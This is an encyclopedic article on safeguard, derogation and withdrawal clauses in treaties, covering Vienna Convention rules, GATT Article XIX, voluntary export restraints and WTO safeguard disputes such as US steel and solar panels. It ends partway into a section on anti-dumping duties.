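# Safeguard, derogation and withdrawal clauses in international agreements

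## What safeguard, derogation and withdrawal clauses are

An escape clause is a treaty term that lets a party lawfully depart from its obligations in part, temporarily or permanently. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* explains that American plans for a new defence system would have violated the treaty. The treaty allowed either side to leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

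Governments that want a treaty to be binding still have reasons to include a way out. When they negotiate, they cannot know how their economies, voters or treaty partners will behave years later. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares a way out to insurance against a treaty that turns out badly. With that insurance, more states ratify, and they accept deeper obligations than they otherwise would. A government in difficulty can also use the clause openly, when without it the government might have stayed in the treaty and secretly broken it.

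The drawback of this insurance is that a government may use the clause whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to put money and political effort into complying themselves. Drafters therefore look for conditions strict enough to deter opportunistic use but lenient enough that states will still sign. If the conditions are too strict, some states stay out, and others join but violate the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome.

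Exit clauses are common, though estimates vary with the sample. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* reports that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60 per cent of 142 randomly selected treaties, most of them bilateral. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An earlier survey of treaties from 1967 to 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent. States also use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 of the 5,416 treaties in his data.

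### Six kinds of clause

In trade law, a safeguard is a temporary import restriction that a state may impose when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The model for safeguard clauses is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose system the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. The emergency tariffs the United States put on steel in 2002 were safeguards. In nuclear agreements, "safeguards" means inspections.

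A derogation is a temporary suspension of some treaty obligations during an emergency, while the state remains a party. Derogations are found mainly in human rights law. The United Kingdom, for example, sent several notices of derogation under the European Convention on Human Rights from 1955 onwards.

General exceptions exempt certain kinds of measures from a treaty's obligations for as long as the measures meet the stated conditions. They do not require an emergency. In a WTO dispute over American restrictions on cross-border gambling, the exception at issue covered public morals and public order. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) quotes the first-instance panel's view that members should have some scope to define those concepts by their own values.

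A non-precluded-measures clause works in much the same way, and the two are hard to tell apart. It says that the treaty does not forbid measures necessary for listed purposes, such as public order or essential security. Lawyers use the name mostly for clauses in investment and friendship treaties. The best-known example is Article XI of the 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina.

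Withdrawal, which some treaties call denunciation, is a party's lawful, unilateral exit from a treaty. In 2007, Bolivia withdrew from the convention that set up the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. A bilateral treaty ends if either party withdraws, but a multilateral treaty normally continues among the remaining parties.

Amendment changes a treaty's obligations, and no party can do it alone, so it is more an alternative to escape than a form of it. When the European Union objected to investment treaties that several candidate countries had made with the United States, those countries had the conflicting provisions amended and kept the treaties.

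These clauses differ in whether the party stays in the treaty, whether its departure from its obligations is temporary, and who decides that the conditions are met.

| Clause | Does the party stay in? | Is the departure temporary? | Who decides whether the conditions are met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Yes | Yes | The importing state first; WTO panels if another member complains |
| Derogation | Yes | Yes | The state first; a human rights court or committee afterwards, where one has jurisdiction |
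| General exception | Yes | Not necessarily | The state first; a court or panel if another party complains |
| Non-precluded-measures clause | Yes | Not necessarily | A tribunal or mainly the state, depending on the wording |
| Withdrawal | No | No, though a state may rejoin | Usually the leaving state alone |
| Amendment | Yes | No | The parties together |

Withdrawing from a treaty often requires less justification than departing from it temporarily. A state must show serious injury to an industry to raise a tariff for a few years, but a state leaving a treaty altogether usually sends a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons, Helfer reports. Drafters more often restrict the timing of withdrawal than require reasons for it. Some treaties bar withdrawal during the first years or allow it only at fixed intervals, and the most common clauses require six or twelve months' notice.

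### The default rules of treaty law

Where a treaty leaves these matters open, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* governs them. States concluded the Convention in 1969, and it entered into force in 1980. Under Article 42, a party may leave or suspend a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows. Article 54 sets out the two ordinary ways to withdraw, which are under the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. A state that ignores the terms and simply stops performing remains a party and may be in breach. Under Article 44, a right to withdraw covers the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so a state normally cannot withdraw from only some of the articles.

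Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that contains no exit clause unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. The wording did not settle a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the draft. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that such treaties bound states indefinitely, with exceptions. Sir Humphrey Waldock wanted to sort them by type, so that states could leave trade treaties and alliances but not boundary, peace or disarmament treaties. The final text has no such list, so governments still argue about what a treaty's "nature" implies.

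North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations human rights treaty without an exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, concluded that no party could leave. The drafters had put exit clauses into a protocol to the Covenant and into other human rights treaties of the period, so the Committee took the omission as deliberate. It also reasoned that the rights belonged to the people of a territory and outlasted changes of government. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, under which North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea sent the Committee its overdue report, and Helfer cites the view that it had accepted that it could not leave.

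A party may also argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this hard. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use this argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change. Article 60 separately allows a party to suspend or end a treaty because of another party's serious breach, but it does not release anyone from humanitarian rules that protect persons. Outside the Convention, a state can plead necessity, a defence under general international law that excuses a breach in grave and imminent peril.

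A state that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, it must then wait at least three months, and if nobody objects it may go ahead. If a party does object, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation. Under Article 68 a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so a waiting period also gives the government time to change its mind.

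Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect, but the rights and obligations that arose while it was a party remain. Under Article 43, so do any duties it also owes under customary international law. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that it could still hear complaints about what the state had done before the withdrawal took effect. Helfer sees these rules as a deterrent because a government cannot lawfully break a rule the day after announcing its exit.

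### "Necessary" and "which it considers necessary"

Much of the litigation over escape clauses depends on a few words in the text. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. Article XXI of GATT allows action that a party "considers necessary" for the same purpose. Nicaragua sued the United States over US military activities at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In its 1986 judgment, the Court compared the two texts and held that judges could decide whether a measure was necessary, because the friendship treaty lacked the word "considers".

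The GATT wording is the standard example of a self-judging clause, whose conditions are met if the invoking party considers them met. Schill and Briese find that courts do not presume a clause is self-judging, even when its subject is sensitive. Drafters have to show that intention clearly, with words such as "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". The withdrawal clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is self-judging because each party "decides" for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred.

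Even explicit wording rarely removes all review. Under clauses modelled on GATT, a state may judge which measures are necessary, but a tribunal still assesses whether a security interest is at stake. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* therefore classes these clauses as partly self-judging. Courts also ask whether the state acted in good faith. France refused to send Djibouti a judicial file, relying on a treaty that let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping would harm its essential interests. In 2008 the International Court of Justice accepted that France had very considerable discretion, but still examined its good faith and found for France on that point. Good-faith review is a low bar, but a government must still be able to connect its measure to the purpose of the clause.

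*Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) describes how states have changed their drafting in response to court rulings. Courts refused to read self-judgment into agreements that didn't mention it, so states wrote it in. Courts then reviewed those clauses for good faith, and some states now draft even stronger wording to keep judges out. Whether that wording will succeed is contested.

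A court may also give a state latitude under a clause that is not self-judging. The European Court of Human Rights does this in emergencies, leaving national authorities a margin of appreciation in judging the situation. Schill and Briese call this deference and distinguish it from discretion, which the treaty grants to the state and which a court could not override without exceeding its powers. Deference is the court's own restraint, so the court can review the state's judgment more strictly in the next case.

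### Seven features of an escape clause

The same seven features describe a tariff safeguard, a human rights derogation and an exit from an arms treaty.

- *Trigger*: the event or finding that opens the clause. Under Article 4 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which El Zeidy, in *The ECHR and States of Emergency*, reproduces, it is an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Many withdrawal clauses have no trigger beyond the party's wish to leave.
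- *Notice*: the formal communication a party must make, and any period that must pass before the invocation takes effect. A derogating state informs the other parties to the Covenant immediately, through the UN Secretary-General, and need not wait.
- *Stated reasons*: the explanation a party owes the others. Derogation clauses require one, and so do a few withdrawal clauses, mostly in arms control. Ahlström found the American explanation of 2002 unpersuasive and saw no sign that the duty to give it had moderated the decision.
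- *Reviewer*: the court, committee or group of parties, if any, that can examine whether the party met the conditions.
- *Time limit*: the date or event that ends the departure. Article 4 sets no maximum. The state must only report when it ends the derogation.
- *Price*: what a party pays for invoking the clause, in compensation, retaliation, procedure, delay or reputation. Under GATT's safeguard clause, exporting countries that received no compensation could withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. Leaving a treaty can carry an unwritten price. Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, estimates that the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. How high the price ought to be is a question that economists have modelled.
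- *Floor*: the obligations that survive the invocation. No emergency permits slavery under the Covenant or the European Convention. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after termination, and Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, study why the time a state stays bound after deciding to leave differs so much between treaties. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims, a state that denounces them during a conflict stays bound until peace has come and the protected persons have gone home.

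## Trade safeguards under GATT, and the export restraints that bypassed them

The safeguard clause in Article XIX of GATT follows an escape clause in a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. Governments used Article XIX openly from 1950, but they increasingly dealt with import surges by having the exporting country limit its own sales, which the article did not provide for.

### The conditions, phrase by phrase

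The surge must come "as a result of unforeseen developments". The negotiators of 1947 expected GATT to last only a few years, until an International Trade Organization replaced it. *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards* (Sykes 2004) explains that in a short agreement, the phrase naturally meant that imports had grown by more than the negotiators could reasonably have expected when they cut the tariff. That organization never came into being, and GATT stayed in force for nearly fifty years. Decades after a tariff cut, it is hard to say what anyone should have foreseen, and governments gradually stopped applying the requirement, which the US Trade Act of 1974 does not mention.

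The surge must also be an effect of "the obligations incurred" under GATT, which include tariff concessions (promises not to raise a tariff above a stated level). Sykes reads this to mean that the surge would not have happened without the concession. Investigators could then compare imports with their level before the concession and ask whether the concession led to the harm.

Sykes argues that once governments dropped this link, they could no longer say clearly what it meant for imports to "cause" an injury. A country imports the difference between what its buyers demand and what its own producers supply at the going price, or M = D(p) − S(p). If wages rise in the domestic industry, domestic supply S falls and imports M rise. An investigator who looks only for a correlation will find more imports alongside a weaker industry and blame the imports, although higher wages caused both.

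In Article XIX, "such increased quantities" can mean an increase in imports relative to domestic production. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, records that the members settled this soon after they concluded GATT. A government could therefore act when imports held steady while domestic production fell. The drafters did not define "serious injury", and a threat of it was enough to justify action.

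Finally, a government may depart from its obligation only "to the extent and for such time as may be necessary" to prevent or remedy the injury. The article sets no maximum period. At a preparatory conference in 1946, one speaker said that emergency action would generally be short-term but that the text did not require this. The United States raised its duties on sheet glass in 1962 and did not fully restore the earlier concession until 1974.

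### Consultation and retaliation

A government had to notify the other members in writing before it acted, "as far in advance as may be practicable", and give the main exporting countries a chance to consult. In critical circumstances it could act first and consult immediately afterwards, and governments did so in many cases.

Exporting countries could not veto the measure. If the talks produced no agreement, they had ninety days from the start of the measure to suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own, after giving thirty days' written notice. GATT's members could jointly disapprove of excessive retaliation, but they never did. When the United States raised its duty on dried figs in 1952, for instance, they formally decided not to disapprove of Turkey's response.

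In the early years governments usually tried to avoid retaliation by offering lower tariffs on other goods as compensation. The GATT secretariat counted eighteen agreements or offers of compensation between 1950 and 1969 but only two between 1970 and 1987. As compensation became rarer, exporting countries turned more often to retaliation. In 1985 the European Economic Community answered Canadian limits on footwear by proposing a one-year ban on Canadian shoes, and the two sides disagreed over its claim to have lost trade worth 58 million Canadian dollars. A 1984 report to the members acknowledged that the threat of retaliation could deter safeguards, but also that some countries could use it more effectively than others. A government therefore risked less by imposing a safeguard that hurt only small exporters than one that hurt the Community.

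### Why a safeguard had to hit every exporter

GATT is based on most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a tariff cut offered to one member applies to all. The drafters reasoned that since governments granted concessions to everyone, they should also withdraw them from everyone. They wrote this into a note to the charter of the planned trade organization, but never copied the note into GATT. Article XIX refers only to action "in respect of such product".

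Members nevertheless held to the rule whenever someone tested it. In 1953, when Japan was seeking to join, they rejected a proposal to allow safeguards against a single country. In 1964 the head of the GATT secretariat suggested that the existing text could be read to allow such safeguards, and they rejected that too. In 1978 the Community restricted imports of Korean television sets into the United Kingdom alone, and many delegations objected. The Community revoked the measure in 1979, after concluding a voluntary export restraint arrangement instead.

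The rule protected small exporters from being singled out, but it made safeguards harder to use. A government worried about one fast-growing supplier had to restrict all the others too, and each of them could demand compensation or retaliate.

### The 1951 hats case

In 1947 the United States lowered its tariff on women's fur felt hats and hat bodies. It withdrew that concession on 1 December 1950 for hats worth more than $9 and up to $24 a dozen, according to Hansard (1950). Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had not met the conditions of Article XIX. Lawyers often call the dispute Hatters' Fur, although the United States imposed a separate safeguard on hatters' fur in 1952.

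A working party of eight countries, including both disputants, examined the conditions one at a time. The United States argued that a change in fashion had brought in imports that nobody expected. The other six members replied that a change in hat styles was not in itself an unforeseen development, but they accepted that American negotiators could not have been expected to foresee how far this one would affect competition.

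The decisive point was injury. Up to mid-1950, imports had risen fast while American production fell or stood still. The working party thought these figures showed some harm but could not tell whether it was serious, which it considered largely a matter of economic and social judgment. It then gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Czechoslovakia had to show that serious injury had neither occurred nor been threatened, and it did not. Because the burden of proof fell on the objecting country, a government could meet the article's hardest condition with inconclusive evidence.

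Czechoslovakia also questioned whether such a steep increase in duty was necessary. The other members answered that nobody could calculate the necessary level in advance, and recommended that the United States review the duty in the light of experience.

The United States had wanted even less scrutiny. It considered Article XIX self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it decided whether it had met the conditions. GATT's *Summary Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1951) shows that the working party rejected this view. Its chairman told the members that they could judge whether a government had respected the article, though in this case they could not decide on serious injury. The Dutch delegate thought falling employment was the real reason for the American action and expected other governments to study the precedent in a recession. The Danish delegate worried that countries now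 seemed free to protect uneconomic industries with high tariffs.

The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation to the Sixth Session* called the findings "much less critical than had been anticipated". It noted that Czechoslovakia would soon lose all its American trade benefits, so restoring the concession would help only other suppliers. The United States had by then compensated France and Italy. It kept the higher duties until June 1956, when it renegotiated the concession.

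International review therefore did little to restrain the United States, though American domestic procedure may have done more. The Danish delegate recalled American officials saying that many industries had asked for an escape from tariff concessions, and that this was the only request the US Tariff Commission had granted.

### What a voluntary export restraint offered both sides

Under a voluntary export restraint, an exporting country limits its own sales to a particular market, usually at the importing government's request. This freed the importing government from nearly every requirement of Article XIX. It did not have to show injury, offer compensation or notify GATT in advance, and it could single out one supplier. Its industry also avoided an expensive investigation with an uncertain result. In 1981 the members agreed to notify measures that served the same purpose as safeguards,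 but only "to the extent possible".

The exporter agreed because it kept the profit that scarcity created. Suppose a foreign company sells 100 cars at $10,000 each, and each costs $9,000 to make and ship. Its profit is $100,000. If a limit of 80 cars pushes the price up to $11,000, its profit rises to $160,000. A tariff of $1,000 could produce the same price and the same 80 sales, but the importing government would collect $80,000, leaving the company a profit of $80,000. Economists call the extra profit under the limit a quota rent, and Sykes describes it as compensation built into the deal.

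Some exporters also had reason to fear what would happen if they refused a restraint. In the 1978 debate over Korean televisions, one speaker complained that importing countries often forced restraints on GATT's weaker members. Chile's experience with apples suggests that a supplier without a deal could have its goods blocked. The Community reached restraint arrangements with four other southern hemisphere countries and then suspended apple imports from Chile. A GATT panel found in 1980 that the suspension broke the rules on non-discrimination.

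Restraining one supplier's exports left importers free to buy from others, as Australia discovered early. In December 1958 Japan agreed to limit its exports of casual footwear to Australia. Australian importers then took out many more licences for shoes from Hong Kong and elsewhere, and in April 1959 Australia resorted to Article XIX anyway.

### Japanese cars, and the spread of restraints

American carmakers first sought protection lawfully, by asking the US International Trade Commission for a safeguard. Under American law, they had to show that imports were a "substantial cause" of their troubles, at least as important as any other. In the Commission's 1980 decision, Commissioner Alberger compared two hypothetical cases. In one, total car sales fell as much as they actually had, but imports kept a constant share of the market. In the other, total sales held steady, but imports gained as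 much share as they actually had. The fall in sales did more damage, so he concluded that weak demand mattered more than imports. The Commission rejected the carmakers' request.

A negative injury finding bars the President from imposing a safeguard, as Grossman and Sykes explain in *United States*, their study of a later steel dispute. The US government nevertheless negotiated an export restraint with Japan, which began in 1981 and lasted several years. The industry got protection even though the injury test had worked as its drafters intended. American buyers paid higher prices as a result, and the scarcity profit went to Japanese companies.

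Other industries obtained similar arrangements. The United States negotiated steel restraints with Japan and Europe in the late 1960s, built a larger network in the 1980s and extended it through 1992. Beginning with cotton in 1961, governments negotiated a special textile regime that divided the main rich-country markets among exporters. Its last version expired at the end of 1994. Sykes cites studies that estimate the annual cost of restraints to the US economy in the tens of billions of dollars.

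The WTO lists 150 actions that governments notified under Article XIX up to 1 January 1995, an average of three to four a year. *Dispute Settlement Practice on Safeguard Measures under the WTO* (Hu, 2003) reports that developed countries took more than 80 per cent of them. By comparison, between 1985 and 1992 alone, governments opened 1,148 investigations into dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices.

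Export restraints are harder to count because governments often kept them secret. Hu cites a 1987 estimate by Kostecki that they covered about 10 per cent of world trade in the early 1980s and had, on average, the effect of a 15 per cent tariff. The estimate is uncertain, but even half that share would be a large volume of trade outside the safeguard rules.

In 1984 GATT's Director-General described these restraints as "clearly contrary" to GATT rules, which generally prohibit export restrictions as well as import restrictions. The restraints were outside GATT only in the sense that governments had not formally brought them before it. The importing government had asked for the restraint and the exporter profited from it, so neither had much reason to complain, and the buyers who bore the cost could not bring a case.

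An export restraint was more open to challenge under GATT if it affected countries outside the deal. After a semiconductor deal with the United States, Japan also discouraged its companies from selling chips below cost in other markets. Japan argued that this was not a restriction because the measures were not legally binding. In 1988 a GATT panel rejected that argument and found that Japan had breached GATT rules.

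### The Uruguay Round bargain

Members failed to agree on new safeguard rules in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s but reached agreement in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and created the WTO. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* was meant, according to its preamble, to restore multilateral control over safeguards and eliminate "measures that escape such control".

Under Article 11 of the agreement, members may not "seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints, orderly marketing arrangements or similar measures. The ban applies to both the government that asks for a restraint and the one that grants it. Members also had to phase out existing restraints within a set period.

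In return, the negotiators made lawful safeguards easier to use. An importing government must still try to offer compensation, but if the talks fail, exporters may not retaliate during the safeguard's first three years, provided that imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure complies with the agreement. This weakens exporters' bargaining position, since refusing a modest offer may leave them with nothing for three years. In exchange, they gained fixed time limits on safeguards, among other new rules.

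Sykes doubts that the ban on export restraints can hold by itself. The two governments that agree to a restraint still share its benefits, so there may be nobody with both a reason and the standing to challenge it. He thinks members will keep to lawful safeguards only if they can use them in practice, but by 2004 WTO judges had ruled against every safeguard they had reviewed.

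## How the WTO has reviewed safeguard measures since 1995

Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a government that wants to restrict imports must first hold a public investigation. Its officials announce the investigation and let importers, exporters and others present evidence, answer each other and argue about whether a safeguard would be in the public interest. The officials then publish a report with "reasoned conclusions" on every relevant issue of fact and law. If another member complains to the WTO, a panel examines that report, so the panel's ruling usually depends on what the officials wrote before the government acted.

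The report must establish serious injury, which Article 4 defines as "a significant overall impairment" in the industry's position. Officials must evaluate all relevant measurable factors, including the imports' market share and the industry's sales, production, productivity, use of capacity, profits and employment. They must also show that imports caused the injury. If something else was harming the industry at the same time, they may not attribute that harm to imports.

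A government notifies the WTO's Committee on Safeguards when it opens an investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. As under GATT, it must also offer the main exporting countries talks on compensation. If they don't agree within 30 days, the exporters may retaliate, subject to the three-year delay agreed in the Uruguay Round. In critical circumstances the government may impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days, but it should refund the money if the full investigation doesn't find injury from imports.

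Under the new time limits, a safeguard may last up to four years. The government may extend it to eight in total if a further investigation finds it still necessary and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. Developing countries may add another two years. A government that expects its safeguard to last more than a year must loosen it at regular intervals, and if it lasts more than three years, the government must review it by the midpoint. After the safeguard ends, the government must normally wait as long as it lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again.

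### The tests on which measures failed

A complaint goes first to a panel, usually of three people. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges.

The Agreement on Safeguards does not mention the "unforeseen developments" of Article XIX. Korea, defending a safeguard on dairy products, and Argentina, defending one on footwear, therefore argued that this condition no longer applied. Both panels agreed, but the Appellate Body overruled both on 14 December 1999. In the footwear report, the WTO's *Argentina* (1999), it reasoned that Article 11 of the new agreement permits emergency action only if it conforms with Article XIX, so a government has to satisfy both texts. It took "unforeseen" to mean "unexpected", which is easier to show than "unforeseeable".

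The Appellate Body did not decide whether either country had met the revived condition, because the panel in the Korean case had made no findings on it and Argentina's measure had already failed on other grounds. Argentina had measured the growth in imports over five years from 1991, although imports fell in 1994 and 1995. The Appellate Body held that an increase must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause serious injury.

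It is unclear whether the negotiators meant to keep the condition. Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, found almost no discussion of it in the drafting record. Mexico proposed adding the phrase to the new agreement, but the other negotiators did not take up the proposal. They may have wanted to drop the condition, or may have overlooked that Article XIX would continue to apply.

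In 2001, a US safeguard on lamb from Australia and New Zealand failed the requirement to separate the effects of imports from other causes of injury. The US International Trade Commission had considered six other possible causes, including the end of a wool subsidy, competition from beef, pork and poultry, and the overfeeding of lambs. The Appellate Body examined only whether the Commission had separated the effects of these causes from those of imports, and found that it had claimed to do so without adequately explaining how. The Appellate Body said governments could choose their own method, but did not describe one that would meet the requirement.

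An earlier dispute over wheat gluten shows why it is difficult to separate the harm caused by imports from the harm caused by other factors. Over five years, US gluten imports rose by 38 per cent and US producers' capacity by 68 per cent. Profits fell, and plants used less of their capacity. The Appellate Body noted that without the expansion, the use of capacity would have fallen only modestly despite the imports. The United States replied that producers had built much of the new capacity before imports rose. By this argument, the expansion did harm only because foreign suppliers took the sales that producers had expected when they invested. The Appellate Body answered that what mattered was when the expansion affected the industry, not when producers invested. Sykes objects that it never explained why the expansion was a separate cause.

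In the dispute over line pipe, a steel pipe for oil and gas, the United States had counted imports from all countries when it assessed the injury but exempted Canada and Mexico, its free-trade partners, from the safeguard. In 2002 the Appellate Body ruled that a government that exempts some countries must show that imports from the remaining ones meet the conditions by themselves. Lawyers call this requirement parallelism. Without it, a government could use Canadian imports to prove an injury and then restrict only Korean ones.

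### The American steel safeguards, 2001 to 2003

In June 2001 the US Trade Representative asked the Commission to investigate steel imports. The Commission divided the products among 27 industries and reported in December. It decided against a safeguard for 15 industries and in favour for eight, and its members split evenly on the other four. The 15 negative decisions prevented the President from acting on those products, so the domestic injury test did restrain the government, although the number of industries does not measure how much steel was involved.

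The Commission had paid little attention to unforeseen developments. In February 2002 it supplied an additional report on them at the Trade Representative's request. In March the President imposed ten safeguards and generally exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan from them.

The European Communities (now the EU) requested consultations on 7 March 2002, according to the case record in antidumping.vn's *Dispute DS248* (2015). Seven other members also complained. The panel ruled against all ten measures on 11 July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld most of its findings on 10 November.

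The panel accepted that American negotiators in 1994 could not have foreseen the Asian financial crisis or how the Soviet Union's dissolution would affect the steel market. But the Commission had described how these events affected steel in general, while the President had restricted particular products. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the authorities had to give a "reasoned conclusion" on unforeseen developments for each safeguard.

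The panel also checked whether the increases in imports were recent. Imports of hot-rolled bar rose by 52.5 per cent from 1996 to 2000, but in the first half of 2001 they were 28.9 per cent lower than a year earlier. The Commission had not accounted for that fall, so the panel rejected its finding of increased imports. The panel accepted the finding for rebar, the steel rods used to reinforce concrete, because imports had tripled and the recent decline was small by comparison.

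The United States removed the safeguards in December 2003, after about 21 months. The Europeans had complained almost immediately, but the final ruling took 20 months. A government that loses at the WTO has to bring its measure into line with the rules, but it does not have to compensate for the period before the ruling, so exporters received nothing for the sales they had already lost. Keeping the safeguards after the ruling would have exposed the United States to earlier retaliation, because the three-year delay on retaliation applies only to safeguards that comply with the agreement.

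### The record of challenges

Zhou and Fang review fourteen disputes between 1995 and 2022. The table gives the year of the last report in each dispute, what the judges found on unforeseen developments, and the overall result, which often also depended on other tests.

| Dispute | Unforeseen developments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korea – Dairy (1999) | No finding on whether Korea met the condition | Against the measure |
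| Argentina – Footwear (1999) | No finding on whether Argentina met the condition | Against the measure |
| US – Wheat Gluten (2000) | No finding | Against the measure |
| US – Lamb (2001) | The official report did not address them | Against the measure |
| US – Line Pipe (2002) | The official report did not address them | Against the measure |
| Argentina – Preserved Peaches (2003) | Argentina called the import surge unforeseen, but did not show this for the events behind it | Against the measure |
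| US – Steel (2003) | Events unforeseen, but not linked to each product | Against the measure |
| Dominican Republic – Safeguard Measures (2012) | No explanation of why the events were unforeseen | Against the measure |
| Ukraine – Passenger Cars (2015) | Ukraine called the import surge unforeseen, but did not show this for the events behind it | Against the measure |
| Indonesia – Iron or Steel Products (2018) | No explanation of why the events were unforeseen | Not a safeguard, because the duty suspended no GATT obligation |
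| India – Iron and Steel Products (2018) | Events unforeseen, but not linked to the imports | Against the measure |
| US – Solar Products (2021) | Condition met | Measure upheld |
| US – Washers (2022) | The official report did not address them | Against the measure |
| EU – Steel (2022) | Events unforeseen, but not linked to the imports | Against the measure |

### Can a government pass these tests?

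Sykes (2003) concluded in *The Safeguards Mess* that governments using safeguards faced "a near certainty" of losing a challenge. He considered it logically impossible for officials to separate the effects of imports from those of rising costs or falling demand, because he did not regard imports as an independent cause of injury.

Sykes also doubts that officials could meet the standard in practice. The steel panel wanted "a more sophisticated and detailed economic analysis" of how unforeseen events had affected each product. To measure how the Asian crisis affected American imports in each of 27 steel industries, economists might need a model of the world market for each. They would often lack the data, and the results would depend on disputed assumptions. Sykes does see one advantage in the revived condition, because what a particular event did to an industry is a clearer question than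 what "increased imports" did.

*Judicial Conflicts between Panels and the Appellate Body* gives Sykes some support, because it finds large disagreements between the two levels of WTO judges over core concepts such as causation. Jones (2004), in *The safeguards mess revisited*, replied that clearer guidelines would help only if governments ought to use safeguards at all. Sykes takes no position on whether they should. He accepts that safeguards protect inefficient industries, but notes that without them governments may return to export restraints or promise fewer tariff cuts.

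Zhou and Fang argue that governments lost because they made little effort to demonstrate unforeseen developments. Officials have to identify an event, explain why negotiators did not expect it, and show with evidence how it increased imports of the product in question. In most cases they skipped the subject or made a few unsupported assertions. Two decades after the Appellate Body ruled that official reports must discuss unforeseen developments, the United States still maintained in the washers dispute that its report did not need to do so.

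The EU came closer to showing that unforeseen events had increased its imports in a 2022 case that Turkey brought against its steel safeguard. The panel agreed that the scale of global overcapacity was unforeseen, as were the American steel tariffs of 2018, which covered almost every country. The EU argued that it only had to show that these events coincided with the rise in imports. The panel required evidence that the events had led to the rise, though less evidence than for the separate test of whether imports caused injury.

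Zhou and Fang make a good case that a careful report could satisfy the condition on unforeseen developments. But their study covers only that condition, so it leaves Sykes's objection to the causation test largely unanswered. The EU case does not settle the matter either, because the EU did not offer the fuller analysis the panel wanted.

### The solar panel ruling of 2021

The one safeguard that survived was an American measure on solar cells and panels, which China challenged. This time the International Trade Commission wrote a ten-page supplement on unforeseen developments, stating that American negotiators had not foreseen that China would support its solar industry in breach of its WTO commitments, build far more capacity than it needed and export much of the output. They also had not foreseen that Chinese producers would respond to American anti-dumping duties by expanding in other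 countries.

The panel accepted all of this. China objected that the Commission had not identified the Chinese policies or explained why they were unforeseen. The panel replied that the Commission could refer to its earlier decisions on Chinese subsidies. It also let the Commission present the evidence on Chinese policies, capacity and imports in separate reports, although earlier panels had wanted officials to connect such evidence themselves.

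Zhou and Fang consider this review too deferential. China negotiated its entry into the WTO between 1986 and 2001, and its five-year plan for 1996 to 2000 already gave priority to solar power. One government project in the 1990s put about 10 billion yuan into the industry. A panel applying the usual standard would have asked why negotiators could not have expected such support to continue. The United States did argue that the scale and speed of China's expansion were what negotiators had not foreseen, but it first said so during the litigation. Earlier panels had refused to consider explanations missing from the official report.

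Zhou and Fang suggest that the panel may have wanted to ease American hostility to the Appellate Body. The United States had complained for years that WTO judges were inventing obligations, including one on unforeseen developments, and had blocked the appointment of new appellate judges. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody can decide it, so the panel's ruling never becomes binding. Lawyers call this appealing into the void, and China did it for the first time in the solar case. The panels in the washers and EU steel disputes returned to the stricter standard a few months later.

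### Anti-dumping duties and the security exception

Governments that want to protect an industry often avoid safeguards. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, observed that more countries were turning to anti-dumping duties while safeguards remained rare. A government that can show dumping may target a single country, owes no compensation and has to prove only "material" injury, a lower standard than the "serious" injury required for safeguards. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023), in *Reassessing the safeguards mess*, argue that erratic rulings led governments to rely more on discriminatory measures.

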